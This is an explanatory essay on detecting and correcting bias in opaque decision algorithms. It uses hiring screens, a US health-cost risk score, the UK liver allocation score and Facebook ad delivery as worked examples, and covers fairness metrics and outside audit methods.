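# Detecting and correcting bias in algorithms that people cannot see into or override

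## What bias, opacity and override mean

Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, whom to hire, whom to lend to and who qualifies for a benefit. The software usually turns facts about a person into a number that somebody then acts on. Such software can put a group at a disadvantage even if nobody who built or bought it wanted that. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), a study of secrecy in these systems, opens with an example from Amazon. The company developed a program to screen CVs that was supposed to make hiring more neutral, but found in tests that it systematically disadvantaged women. Whether anyone can find and correct such a fault depends on what they can see of the system and what they have the power to change.

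Scholars use the term "algorithmic bias" broadly. Birhane's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Algorithmic Bias*, applies it to unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate results along lines of race, gender or other attributes, so almost any unequal result counts. A narrower definition is more useful for deciding whether a system needs repair: algorithmic bias is a systematic disadvantage that an algorithm's outputs give one group and that the purpose of the decision does not justify. The last condition distinguishes bias from mere disparity. For example, a fire service that makes recruits carry a heavy load up a ladder will probably pass fewer women than men. The gap is merely a disparity if firefighters have to carry such loads, but it is a bias if the service uses the same test to choose its accountants.

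### One decision, step by step

A company receives thousands of applications for sales jobs and buys a program to sort them. It wants to know who would make a good employee, but no personnel file records that quality, which is called the construct. The developer therefore picks a target variable, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct, such as monthly sales or the number of late arrivals. The developer then trains the program on the files of past employees, and the program searches for combinations of inputs (education, earlier jobs, home address) that went with good values of the target variable. Training has an objective, a quantity to maximise or minimise. Here the program minimises its prediction error. The finished model gives each new applicant a score, say from 0 to 100. A threshold of 70 turns the score into a recommendation, which a recruiter reads before deciding.

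A difference between groups can enter at any of these points. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a Council of Europe study, builds on a list by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst and begins with the target variable. Suppose the company counts punctual people as good employees. Poorer staff tend to live further from work and arrive late more often because of traffic and unreliable trains. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, judging staff by punctuality puts them at a disadvantage even when they outsell their colleagues.

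A difference can also come from the training data. In the 1980s, a British medical school with more applicants than it could handle built a program to sort them, using earlier years' admission files as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier decisions had done so. Data collection can also distort a model's results even when each record is true. Police who stop more people in one neighbourhood will record more crime there, and a model trained on those records will rate the neighbourhood's residents as riskier.

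Removing a protected trait, such as race or sex, from an algorithm's inputs is not enough to prevent bias, because other inputs can serve as proxies for that trait. For example, a home address often reveals a good deal about a person's race.

Raising the threshold can widen the relative gap between two groups' pass rates even when the model stays the same. Suppose scores in both groups follow the same bell curve, except that the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower. With a threshold at the first group's average, 50% of the first group and 31% of the second pass, a ratio of 0.62. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation lowers the pass rates to 16% and 7%, a ratio of 0.42. A manager who raises the threshold because applications have doubled therefore widens the relative gap, perhaps without knowing it.

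The recruiter comes last and may add a prejudice, remove one, or accept the screening result. Zuiderveen Borgesius considers the risk of discrimination similar in many respects for fully and partly automated decisions, because people may follow a computer's advice blindly or use it to reduce their own responsibility.

### Treatment, impact and the question of justification

Anti-discrimination law in the United States distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a program deducts points from women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that falls harder on one group without sufficient justification. The punctuality score might count as disparate impact, depending on how much punctuality matters in the job. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment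 in the Digital Age* that under the 1964 Civil Rights Act, a screening device has to measure what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, the employment part of the Act.

For decades, the agency's 1978 guidelines explained how to apply that test. Under the version still in force in 2024 (EEOC, 2024), an investigator first compared selection rates, meaning the share of each group that received the outcome in question. A rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then had to justify the procedure, normally with a study linking it to job performance. If two procedures served the employer about equally well, the employer was to use the one with the smaller adverse impact. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the same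 requirements may apply to selection tools that use artificial intelligence.

Federal agencies have since turned away from this approach. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission argued that such cases exceed its authority when they allege no specific intent, and that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC approved a final rule in December 2026 rescinding the 1978 guidelines. Disparate impact remains in the statute, which an agency cannot repeal, and the four-fifths ratio remains a simple way to describe a gap. The objection about race-conscious decisions has some merit, since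 an employer who fears a lawsuit may start hiring to keep the ratios in line. But a rule confined to intent would miss most of the faults described above, including that of the company that chose punctuality with no group in mind.

### The measures, in one table

The following table applies the rates from a worked example in a University of Toronto lecture to the hiring case and shows them as counts of people, with 100 applicants in each group. "Positive" means that the program recommends the applicant.

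| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, would do the job well | 48 | 40 |
| Recommended, would do it badly (false positives) | 12 | 10 |
| Rejected, would do it well (false negatives) | 4 | 5 |
| Rejected, would do it badly | 36 | 45 |
| **Selection rate** | 60% | 50% |
| **False positive rate** (share of unsuitable people recommended) | 12 of 48 = 25% | 10 of 55 = 18% |
| **False negative rate** (share of suitable people rejected) | 4 of 52 = 8% | 5 of 45 = 11% |
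| **Calibration:** recommended people who would do well | 48 of 60 = 80% | 40 of 50 = 80% |
| **Calibration:** rejected people who would do well | 4 of 40 = 10% | 5 of 50 = 10% |

The selection rates of 50 and 60 percent have a ratio of 0.83, just above four-fifths. Under the old guidelines, a gap within that limit could still count if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a gap beyond it might not count if it rested on a handful of people. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about 15 times in 100. With 1,000 in each group, it would do so less than once in 10,000 times.

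A program is calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. The program in the table is calibrated because, in both groups, applicants it recommends have an 80% chance of success and applicants it rejects have a 10% chance. Even so, a suitable applicant from group B is more likely to be rejected than a suitable applicant from group A.

No adjustment can remove every such difference while the groups differ in their share of suitable people (52 and 45 in the table). Call that share *p*, and let *v* be the share of recommended people who would do well. Out of everyone in the group, a fraction *p* × (1 − false negative rate) is both suitable and recommended. For each of these people there are (1 − *v*)/*v* unsuitable people who also get a recommendation. Dividing by the unsuitable share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives

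false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − false negative rate).

If *v* is the same for both groups but *p* differs, the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups unless the program produces no false positives.

This result underlies the best-known dispute in the field, over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica took the tool's unequal error rates as a sign of unfairness, and its makers replied that it was calibrated. Both can be right about the figures. Some philosophers hold that only calibration is necessary for fairness, because a perfectly fair predictor can fail the other tests when groups differ. That argument is strongest when the recorded outcome measures what it is meant to measure. If "does the job well" really means "arrives on time", the 52 and the 45 already contain the fault,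 and calibration to that outcome does not show that the tool is fair.

In practice, no employer could complete this table, because it includes how the rejected applicants would have performed. True outcomes are known only for the people the system or its users selected, which is called the problem of selective labels. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is sceptical of the whole approach and finds at best a nebulous link between an algorithm's statistical properties and what happens to people. Cofone and Strandburg would use the measures more modestly. They would treat a strong disparity in errors or outcomes as a reason to demand an explanation and further disclosure, and the decision-maker would be free to rebut the suspicion. That seems the right way to use a table like this one. It can justify an inquiry, which then has to establish whether the purpose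 of the decision justifies the gap.

### Opacity to whom

A system is opaque to a person who cannot learn how or why it produces its outputs, so the same program can be clear to its developer and opaque to everyone else. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that decision systems are often opaque to the people they affect, and that those based on machine learning are typically opaque to experts too.

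In a 2016 article on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. A company or state agency may deliberately keep the workings secret. The code may be available to people who lack the training to read it. The third source is the model itself, because when thousands or millions of learned quantities combine to produce a score, even a specialist with full access may find no reason that a person can understand. These problems need largely different remedies. A court order can end secrecy without helping a lay reader understand the code, and an expert witness is of little help while the vendor withholds the model.

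Cofone and Strandburg think the debate has focused too much on complexity. In their view, developers can disclose substantial information about even the models that are hardest to understand, including the characteristics of their training data and their main design parameters. They are suspicious of deliberate opacity and the usual excuses for it, namely trade secrets and the fear that applicants will "game" a system they understand.

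Much everyday opacity arises simply because people aren't shown how a system works. For example, a clerk might use a simple scoring formula with twelve weights but see only "62, not recommended", because nobody put the weights on the screen. To the clerk, the formula is as opaque as a neural network. The clerk's employer may understand little more. Organisations often deploy systems for which other people have already made many of the important choices, as Zuiderveen Borgesius observes, and the effects of those choices may become apparent only in use. Burrows warns of qualified people losing out for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain.

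Opacity hides some facts about a program better than others. Given a list of applicants, their groups and the program's recommendations, an analyst could calculate the selection rates in the table above without seeing the code, but could not tell from the list why the rates differ. A rejected applicant could not detect even the disparity, because it exists only across many cases and the applicant knows of one.

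### Override and system correction

An override is a human decision that replaces the system's output in a single case. Many organisations cite the power to override as their safeguard, but there are three distinct situations in which it does not constrain an algorithm.

Some algorithms let a reviewer override an output without showing the reasons for it. For example, a recruiter who sees "62, not recommended" can click "invite anyway" but has only a hunch to weigh against the score. The recruiter cannot tell whether a low score reflects a missing qualification or a long commute.

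Other systems have no override. A hiring program, for example, may send rejections automatically before any recruiter opens the applicants' files. The effect is the same when the software has an override button but the clerk has no authority to press it.

In the remaining situation, a reviewer can override individual decisions, but the fault lies in the algorithm's objective, as when a hospital's software predicts medical spending instead of medical need. This situation is the easiest to overlook because the reviewer may have both full information and full authority. For example, a recruiter who notices that a strong candidate lost points for living far away can override that candidate's score, but the model will still favor short commutes when it scores later applicants, most of whom the recruiter will never meet.

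The table shows another reason why case-by-case review can miss a group difference. In both groups, one in ten rejected applicants would have done well, so a reviewer with perfect judgement who reads every rejected file will find the same proportion of mistakes in each group. The higher false negative rate in group B shows up only when someone divides the mistakes in each group by the number of suitable people in that group, and individual files don't contain that number.

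The other kind of remedy, system correction, changes the objective, data, model or threshold and so alters all later outputs. In the sales example, it could mean retraining the model with sales figures instead of punctuality as the target variable. The recruiter cannot do this, and often the employer cannot either, because the vendor controls the model. A record of overrides may help bring about a correction if someone with power over the system reads it.

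Correcting a biased system and overriding its individual decisions are both necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes the complaint that a person fared worse than others from the complaint that a person did not get the treatment they were due. Correcting the system mainly addresses the first complaint, and only for people who apply afterwards. An applicant whom the old model rejected still needs someone to reopen the file.

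## Finding out what the system optimises

To detect a fault like the hiring program's reliance on punctuality, someone has to find out what a program predicts, compare that with what the user wants to know, and check whether the two differ more for one group than for another.

### How a correct prediction can disadvantage a group

Suppose a hospital has limited places in an extra-care programme and wants to give them to its sickest patients, meaning those who will have the most chronic illnesses next year. The developer instead trains a model to predict next year's medical spending, because insurers record every dollar. Patients in group A cost $1,000 a year for each illness. Patients in group B cost $800, because they live further from a clinic and see doctors less often. The hospital gives a place to anyone whose predicted spending reaches $4,000.

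A patient from group A qualifies with four illnesses, but a patient from group B needs five, because with four their predicted spending is only $3,200. Every prediction is correct, and the developer may never have thought about either group.

The size of the disadvantage follows from one number per group. Let *c* be a group's average spending per illness, and assume that it is the same at every level of illness. If the score is calibrated to spending, patients with a score of *s* dollars cost *s* dollars on average, so their average number of illnesses is

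illnesses at score *s* = *s* / *c*.

Dividing group B's figure by group A's gives 1,000/800, or 1.25. At any given score, patients from group B have 25% more illnesses than patients from group A.

The formula also shows that a poor target variable can be harmless. If every patient cost $500 per illness, ranking patients by spending would still put them in the right order. The bias arises because *c*, the cost per illness, differs between the groups, and predicting spending more accurately doesn't remove that difference. The same reasoning applies to other objectives. In advertising auctions, some groups' attention costs more, and in American tax audits, a different objective can reverse a racial disparity.

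### A health score that predicted spending

A commercial algorithm in American hospitals closely resembled this example. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Their examination was unusually complete because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, as well as data on the patients' later health. Hospitals used the scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

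The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict their total medical spending in the following year. Its developer had excluded race from the inputs. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

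At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. These measurements are a useful check because the number of diagnoses depends partly on how often a patient sees a doctor.

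Spending showed almost no such gap. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the score was well calibrated for spending, its target variable. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits and more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including poverty, transport, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Their data could not separate these causes, but the score would be biased whichever mattered most.

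To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next pair to be exchanged were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained model would probably have produced a smaller change. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can fully predict, and it exchanged patients in only one direction, leaving sick White patients below the threshold.

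Comparing selection rates alone would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but nearly 18% of those above the 97th percentile, so they were selected at a higher rate than White patients, though still too low a rate for how ill they were.

#### Retraining on other targets

The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. All three excluded race and differed only in the target variable: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

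| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top 3%. The new model predicted total costs less well, with that group accounting for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%. The two models predicted avoidable costs almost equally well.

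The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own national data, covering almost 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this change on data, and the 2019 article described a rollout only as a goal.

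Doctors had corrected little of the problem in individual cases. Black patients made up 19.2% of enrolled patients, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

Avoidable costs would suit even a hospital that cared mostly about saving money, on the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues give. They grant that cost was a reasonable choice, since saving money was part of the programme's aim, and a defender of the original score could argue that the hospital therefore measured what it wanted. But they say that such programmes do not cut costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care. The table shows that targeting avoidable costs also raised the Black share, to 21%.

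The study does not establish what hospitals use now, because its patients were treated more than a decade ago and a vendor may have changed its target variable since. In 2019 the problem extended well beyond one company. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016 and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that buys a "risk score" in 2026 therefore still needs to ask which outcome the score predicts.

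### A liver score that stops counting after five years

In the American case, the target variable was the wrong quantity. A target variable can also be the right quantity measured over too short a period. The United Kingdom's system for allocating donated livers has this fault, which puts younger adults at a disadvantage.

Before 2018, donated livers went to transplant centres by region, and doctors at each centre chose the recipient. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the service, began to offer many livers to named patients on a national list. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. For most adults, the order of the list depends on a Transplant Benefit Score, which is the difference between how long the patient is predicted to live with this particular liver and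 how long they are predicted to live without a transplant. The patient with the highest score receives the first offer.

The score uses 28 variables describing the donor and the patient. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the list of variables distracted from a more important choice, the decision to count survival only up to five years after the transplant. The developers chose that period because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

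An invented pair of patients shows the effect. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that doctors know exactly how long each would live.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 35 | 13 |
| Full gain | 35 − 3 = 32 | 13 − 1 = 12 |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The younger patient gains 20 more years than the older one, but the cap puts the older patient first because it removes 30 years from the younger patient's benefit and eight from the older patient's.

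The cap also changes what the score measures. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most groups have an expected survival of about 4.5 years within that window. Because the post-transplant half of the calculation is nearly the same for everyone, the ranking depends mostly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, because the new system's developers had presented survival after the transplant as the main reason for it.

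Whether the result is unfair depends partly on what the scheme is for. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three possible goals: treat the sickest first, get the most life from each organ, or choose the patient who gains most from the transplant. The first goal favours the 62-year-old in the table, and the other two favour the 30-year-old. The scheme officially follows the third goal, but the cap makes it behave much like the first.

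That behaviour is reasonable if the 30-year-old can wait for another liver and the 62-year-old probably cannot, because treating the older patient first may then save both. The gain from treating the younger patient first is the full 32 years only if that patient would never get another offer. But the defence holds only if another offer comes in time, which is less likely when the system keeps ranking younger patients low. The defence also ignores the years younger patients spend ill while they wait. If the health service prefers to treat the sickest first, it can defend that choice openly.

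#### The warning and the reply

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned in comments submitted through official channels that the cap would underestimate younger patients' gain in years of life. The cap still went into the first version of the score and remained in the 2022 revision. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have recognised how severe the effect was.

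A *Financial Times* investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues summarise, brought the issue to a wider public in November 2023. It followed a 31-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis who learned by accident that the score existed. The newspaper reported that her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of the algorithm, that physicians could not override the score, and that patients had no way to appeal. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

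The health service disputed claims of this kind. A spokesperson said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes. These figures disprove the claim that young adults could never come first, but showing that they had an equal chance would require knowing how many people of each age were waiting and how ill they were.

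The score reportedly has no override, but it does not govern every liver. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most urgent patients come before anyone the score ranks. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, the transplant centre chooses the recipient. Such donors supplied about a quarter of the livers transplanted in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Doctors therefore have discretion over some organs, but this does not let them correct a patient's place on the national list.

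#### An implausible result for cancer patients

Another fault in the score came from the data. Its model of survival on the waiting list predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. As a result, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

A doctor would probably have questioned that prediction at once. But the error was hard to see in the model, even though Narayanan and colleagues note that its equations were of an interpretable type. The developers had used one set of equations for patients with cancer and another for those without, because the data came from separate sources. The two populations may have differed in age or general health. Each set of equations could look sensible when read alone, and the absurd result appeared only when someone put the same patient through both.

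NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. The revision addressed the disadvantage to cancer patients but kept the five-year cap. An organisation can therefore correct one bias and leave another in place, especially if it checks the predictions for errors but never reconsiders what the system predicts.

#### Deaths on the waiting list

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after a transplant did not get worse.

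Later figures are less striking. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports the share of patients who died or became too ill for the list within a year of joining it. That share was 10% to 11% before the scheme, 6% in the first year, 12% among those who joined in 2020/21, during the pandemic, and 8% among those who joined in 2023/24. Only 61% of the 2023/24 group received a transplant within a year, compared with 65% to 71% before the scheme. Even so, a smaller share of them died or became too ill than before the scheme, as one would expect from a score that is good at finding urgent cases.

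However, these are comparisons over time, and the scheme introduced the score at the same time as it replaced regional lists with a national one. The national list alone could have helped very ill patients in regions with few livers. The complaint about age could also be true even though deaths fell, because counting deaths on the list gives the same weight to a patient who loses five years of life as to one who loses forty.

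#### The state of the scheme in 2026

NHS Blood and Transplant commissioned a formal review. In *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), PSC Support and other charities again asked for more weight on years of life beyond the fifth, now that longer records exist. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in young adults.

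The review's draft accepted much of the criticism, judging by the charity's reply of September 2025. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, adopt a need-based score that includes quality of life, and create an appeals process. It also proposed a tool for calculating priority scores. The charity complained that some changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

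At the end of 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had completed its review and that implementation would follow. In July 2026, more than a decade after the first warning, Mehew and colleagues still described the Transplant Benefit Score as part of the current scheme, even though the objection had official support.

### Why changing the inputs may not help

Deleting a protected trait from a system's inputs leaves its proxies in place. The American health score never used race, but its inputs included past costs, which were enough to reproduce the racial gap.

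Adding an input to a model can even create a gap between groups. Suppose the two groups in the invented hospital are the same size and equally ill. A model whose only input is the number of illnesses predicts the average cost, $900 per illness, for everybody. With a threshold of $4,000, patients from both groups qualify at five illnesses. If the developer adds last year's spending as an input, the model can distinguish patients who cost $1,000 per illness from those who cost $800, even without a group label. Its predictions improve, but group A again qualifies at four illnesses and group B at five, so the model is also more biased.

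The three retrained health models had identical inputs but selected very different groups of people, which is evidence that the target variable can matter more than the inputs.

The liver score is a harder case because age is a direct input. Removing age would probably help younger patients somewhat, since the model could no longer use their youth to predict longer survival without a transplant. But other inputs may partly reveal age, and the score would still not count survival beyond five years. The predictions might also become less accurate for everyone. Narayanan and colleagues dislike this remedy, although they concede that it may be easier to defend to the public. Longer follow-up would address the cause more directly, but records that cover 20 years come from patients who had their transplants 20 years ago, when treatment was different.

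### Recovering an objective that nobody has disclosed

In both cases, investigators knew the target variable, but a purchaser or auditor often has to find it first. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) offer a procedure in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, based on work with dozens of health organisations. They distinguish algorithms that have the right target but perform worse for some groups from algorithms that have the wrong target. The pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen through the skin, is an example of the first kind because it performs worse in Black patients. They found that wrong targets were far more common in their work, though organisations that seek such help may not be typical.

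The procedure begins with a list of every algorithm in use. This can take some effort, because staff may not think of a risk score as an algorithm. The *Playbook* recommends interviewing people who make decisions and searching databases for column names containing words such as "score", "risk" or "predict". It also recommends putting one senior person in charge of the list.

For each algorithm, the investigator then writes down the construct before looking at any results. To identify it, the investigator asks staff which decision the score helps them make. In the *Playbook*'s example, a health team calls its product a "risk engine". When questioned further, the team explains that it uses the product to find patients whose health is likely to get worse, so that they can receive extra help. The ideal target is therefore the need for care that such help could meet. Writing this down early makes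 it harder to accept whatever the vendor measured as what the hospital wanted.

**Documents** are the quickest way to find the actual target. The team in the example could not name it, but according to the developer's promotional material, the model predicted a patient's healthcare costs over the next year. An investigator should look for a quantity, a unit and a period, such as "total medical spending, in dollars, over 12 months". "Risk" alone is too vague. Validation reports are often more informative than brochures, because a developer who reports accuracy has to state what the model was predicting. The liver score shows that the period matters as much as the quantity.

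The tender and contract can help show what a system optimises. The tender may specify the outcome the purchaser wanted predicted, and a performance clause may name the measure by which the parties will judge the product. If the vendor's fee depends on savings, the model is more likely to predict spending. These terms are only clues, since the model may not predict what the contract specifies. If the contract doesn't name the target variable, the purchaser can ask the vendor to state it in writing and make the answer a condition of renewal.

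**Data** provide a check on both. The investigator needs past scores, the group each person belongs to and several later outcomes that might be the target. The steps are:

1. Sort people into bands by score, such as the top 5% and the next 5%.
2. Within each band, calculate the average of every candidate outcome separately for each group.
3. Look for the outcome that rises steadily with the score and is nearly equal across groups within each band.
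4. Compare that outcome with the construct, using the same bands.

In the invented hospital, patients in the band around $4,000 would cost about the same in both groups, but those in one group would have four illnesses and those in the other would have five. That pattern suggests that the system's target is spending. The American health score showed the same pattern. Costs differed between the groups by about 4% in the top band, while the number of illnesses differed by 26% at the 97th percentile.

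The inference can fail in several ways. A model that predicts its target badly for one group will show a gap between groups even on that target, so an investigator might wrongly reject it. Closely related outcomes, such as total spending and spending on hospital care, may fit almost equally well. The program can also change the outcomes, since extra care may keep patients healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues ran separate checks to rule out a large effect of this kind. An investigator without such checks can start with people just below the threshold, who received similar scores but were not automatically given a place.

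Ordinary accuracy checks cannot replace comparing what a score predicts with what it is meant to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues point out in the *Playbook* that the cost-based score would have passed those checks. Software cannot discover that a hospital wanted to measure need unless a person specifies it.

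## Testing a system from the outside

Comparing scores with later outcomes requires records that usually only the system's owner or its customers have. Someone without those records can still test the system by changing one input at a time and comparing the outputs. Researchers tested employers this way long before hiring software existed, by sending them fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

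### A paired test, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring program treats applicants differently depending on whether their names suggest they belong to group A or group B. The auditor writes 500 CVs that suit the vacancy, some strong and some weak, because a name may matter only for applicants near the threshold. The auditor makes two copies of each CV, gives one a group A name and the other a group B name, and changes nothing else. Both copies list the same qualifications, so qualifications cannot explain a difference between the two outputs.

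The auditor should randomize everything else, such as which copy goes in first and which name from a long list each CV receives. The list has to be long because a single name may have associations of its own. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a test of language models that screen résumés, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. If the program would detect two identical CVs, the auditor can instead send one copy of each and toss a coin to decide which group its name comes from. The result is less precise because the two groups' CVs are then equally good only on average.

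Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Recommended with a group B name | Rejected with a group B name |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended with a group A name** | 255 | 45 |
| **Rejected with a group A name** | 15 | 185 |

The program recommends 300 of the 500 CVs (60%) under group A names and 270 (54%) under group B names, a gap of six percentage points. For 440 CVs the name made no difference. Of the 60 for which it did, 45 went in group A's favour. If the name had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 7,000 tests. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

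√(45 + 15 − (45 − 15)² / 500) / 500 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of three to nine points. An auditor who ignored the pairing and treated the CVs as two unrelated groups of 500 would get an interval from just below zero to 12 points, and so could not rule out chance.

Reusing the same material also affects the uncertainty of a test's results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a test of language models that used 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants, four for each of 6,006 real job postings. Pairs written for the same posting share its peculiarities, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated pairs.

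The ratio of the two selection rates in the example is 0.9, well above the 0.8 threshold in the old four-fifths guideline. But the paired result is harder to defend than an ordinary gap in selection rates, because no job requires a particular kind of name.

The same test would miss the fault in the program that rewarded punctuality. Both copies of a CV have the same address, so a penalty for long commutes lowers both scores equally. The auditor has to vary the address too, and then argue about whether distance matters to the job. The American health score would also have passed a test that changed only a patient's race, because race was not among its inputs. An outsider who could submit invented patients might have caught the problem by keeping their illnesses fixed and lowering their past spending.

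### How an auction can favour men

Online advertising suits outside tests because anyone can buy an advertisement, and the platform reports some information about who received it. The advertiser chooses a target audience, such as all adults in a country. The platform then selects which of those people see the advertisement, a stage called delivery.

Facebook, which belongs to Meta, holds an auction whenever it has a space to fill on someone's screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advertisement's value in that auction:

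total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The advertisement with the highest total value wins. Most advertisers only set a budget and let Meta bid for them.

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click on a job advertisement, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 2% of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, the advertisement is worth 2 cents in every auction. One day, 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the target audience come online. Shops pay more to reach women, so the best rival advertisement is worth less than 2 cents in 600 of the auctions for men but only 400 of those for women. The job advertisement therefore reaches 600 men and 400 women. Even if women were more interested and their predicted click rate rose to 2.2%, the employer might win only 450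 of the auctions for women.

Predicted clicks can produce a gap without any difference in price. If women clicked on similar advertisements half as often as men in the past, this one is worth only 1 cent in an auction for a woman. It will lose many of those auctions, including some for women who would have applied. Those women never see it, so they cannot correct the prediction by clicking on it.

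Neither gap helps an employer who wants everybody to hear of a vacancy. A platform might argue that it has to ration the attention it sells and that price is a neutral way to do so. This argument is weaker for job adverts than for adverts in general, because the law restricts unequal treatment in jobs and who sees the adverts depends on what shops will pay to reach women.

### A careers advertisement in 191 countries

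The price mechanism is the main finding of Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), *Algorithmic Bias? An Empirical Study of Apparent Gender-Based Discrimination*. They ran a Facebook advertisement for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, targeting men and women over 18 in 191 countries. Facebook showed it 28% more often to men (about 2.53 million times) than to women (about 1.98 million times), and 45% more often to men among people aged 35 to 44.

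Lambrecht and Tucker then looked for the reason the algorithm showed the ad to women less often than to men. Click rates did not explain the gap, since women clicked on 0.167% of the showings they received and men on 0.131%. A shortage of women on Facebook did not explain it either, because women were the more active users. The researchers also compared countries by women's education, women's labour market participation and an index of equality, and found no sign that the gap reflected local prejudice.

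The remaining explanation was price. In separate data, advertisers paid more on average to reach women, and the premium was largest at the ages where the gap was widest. This may have been because women were more likely than men to buy something after clicking on an advertisement, as they were in one online retailer's records. However, Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* puts the average premium at a tiny fraction of a cent, on clicks that cost around 12 cents for either sex. A small difference can decide many auctions if the bids are close together, but Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the rival bids or vary the price of women's attention, so this part of the evidence is circumstantial.

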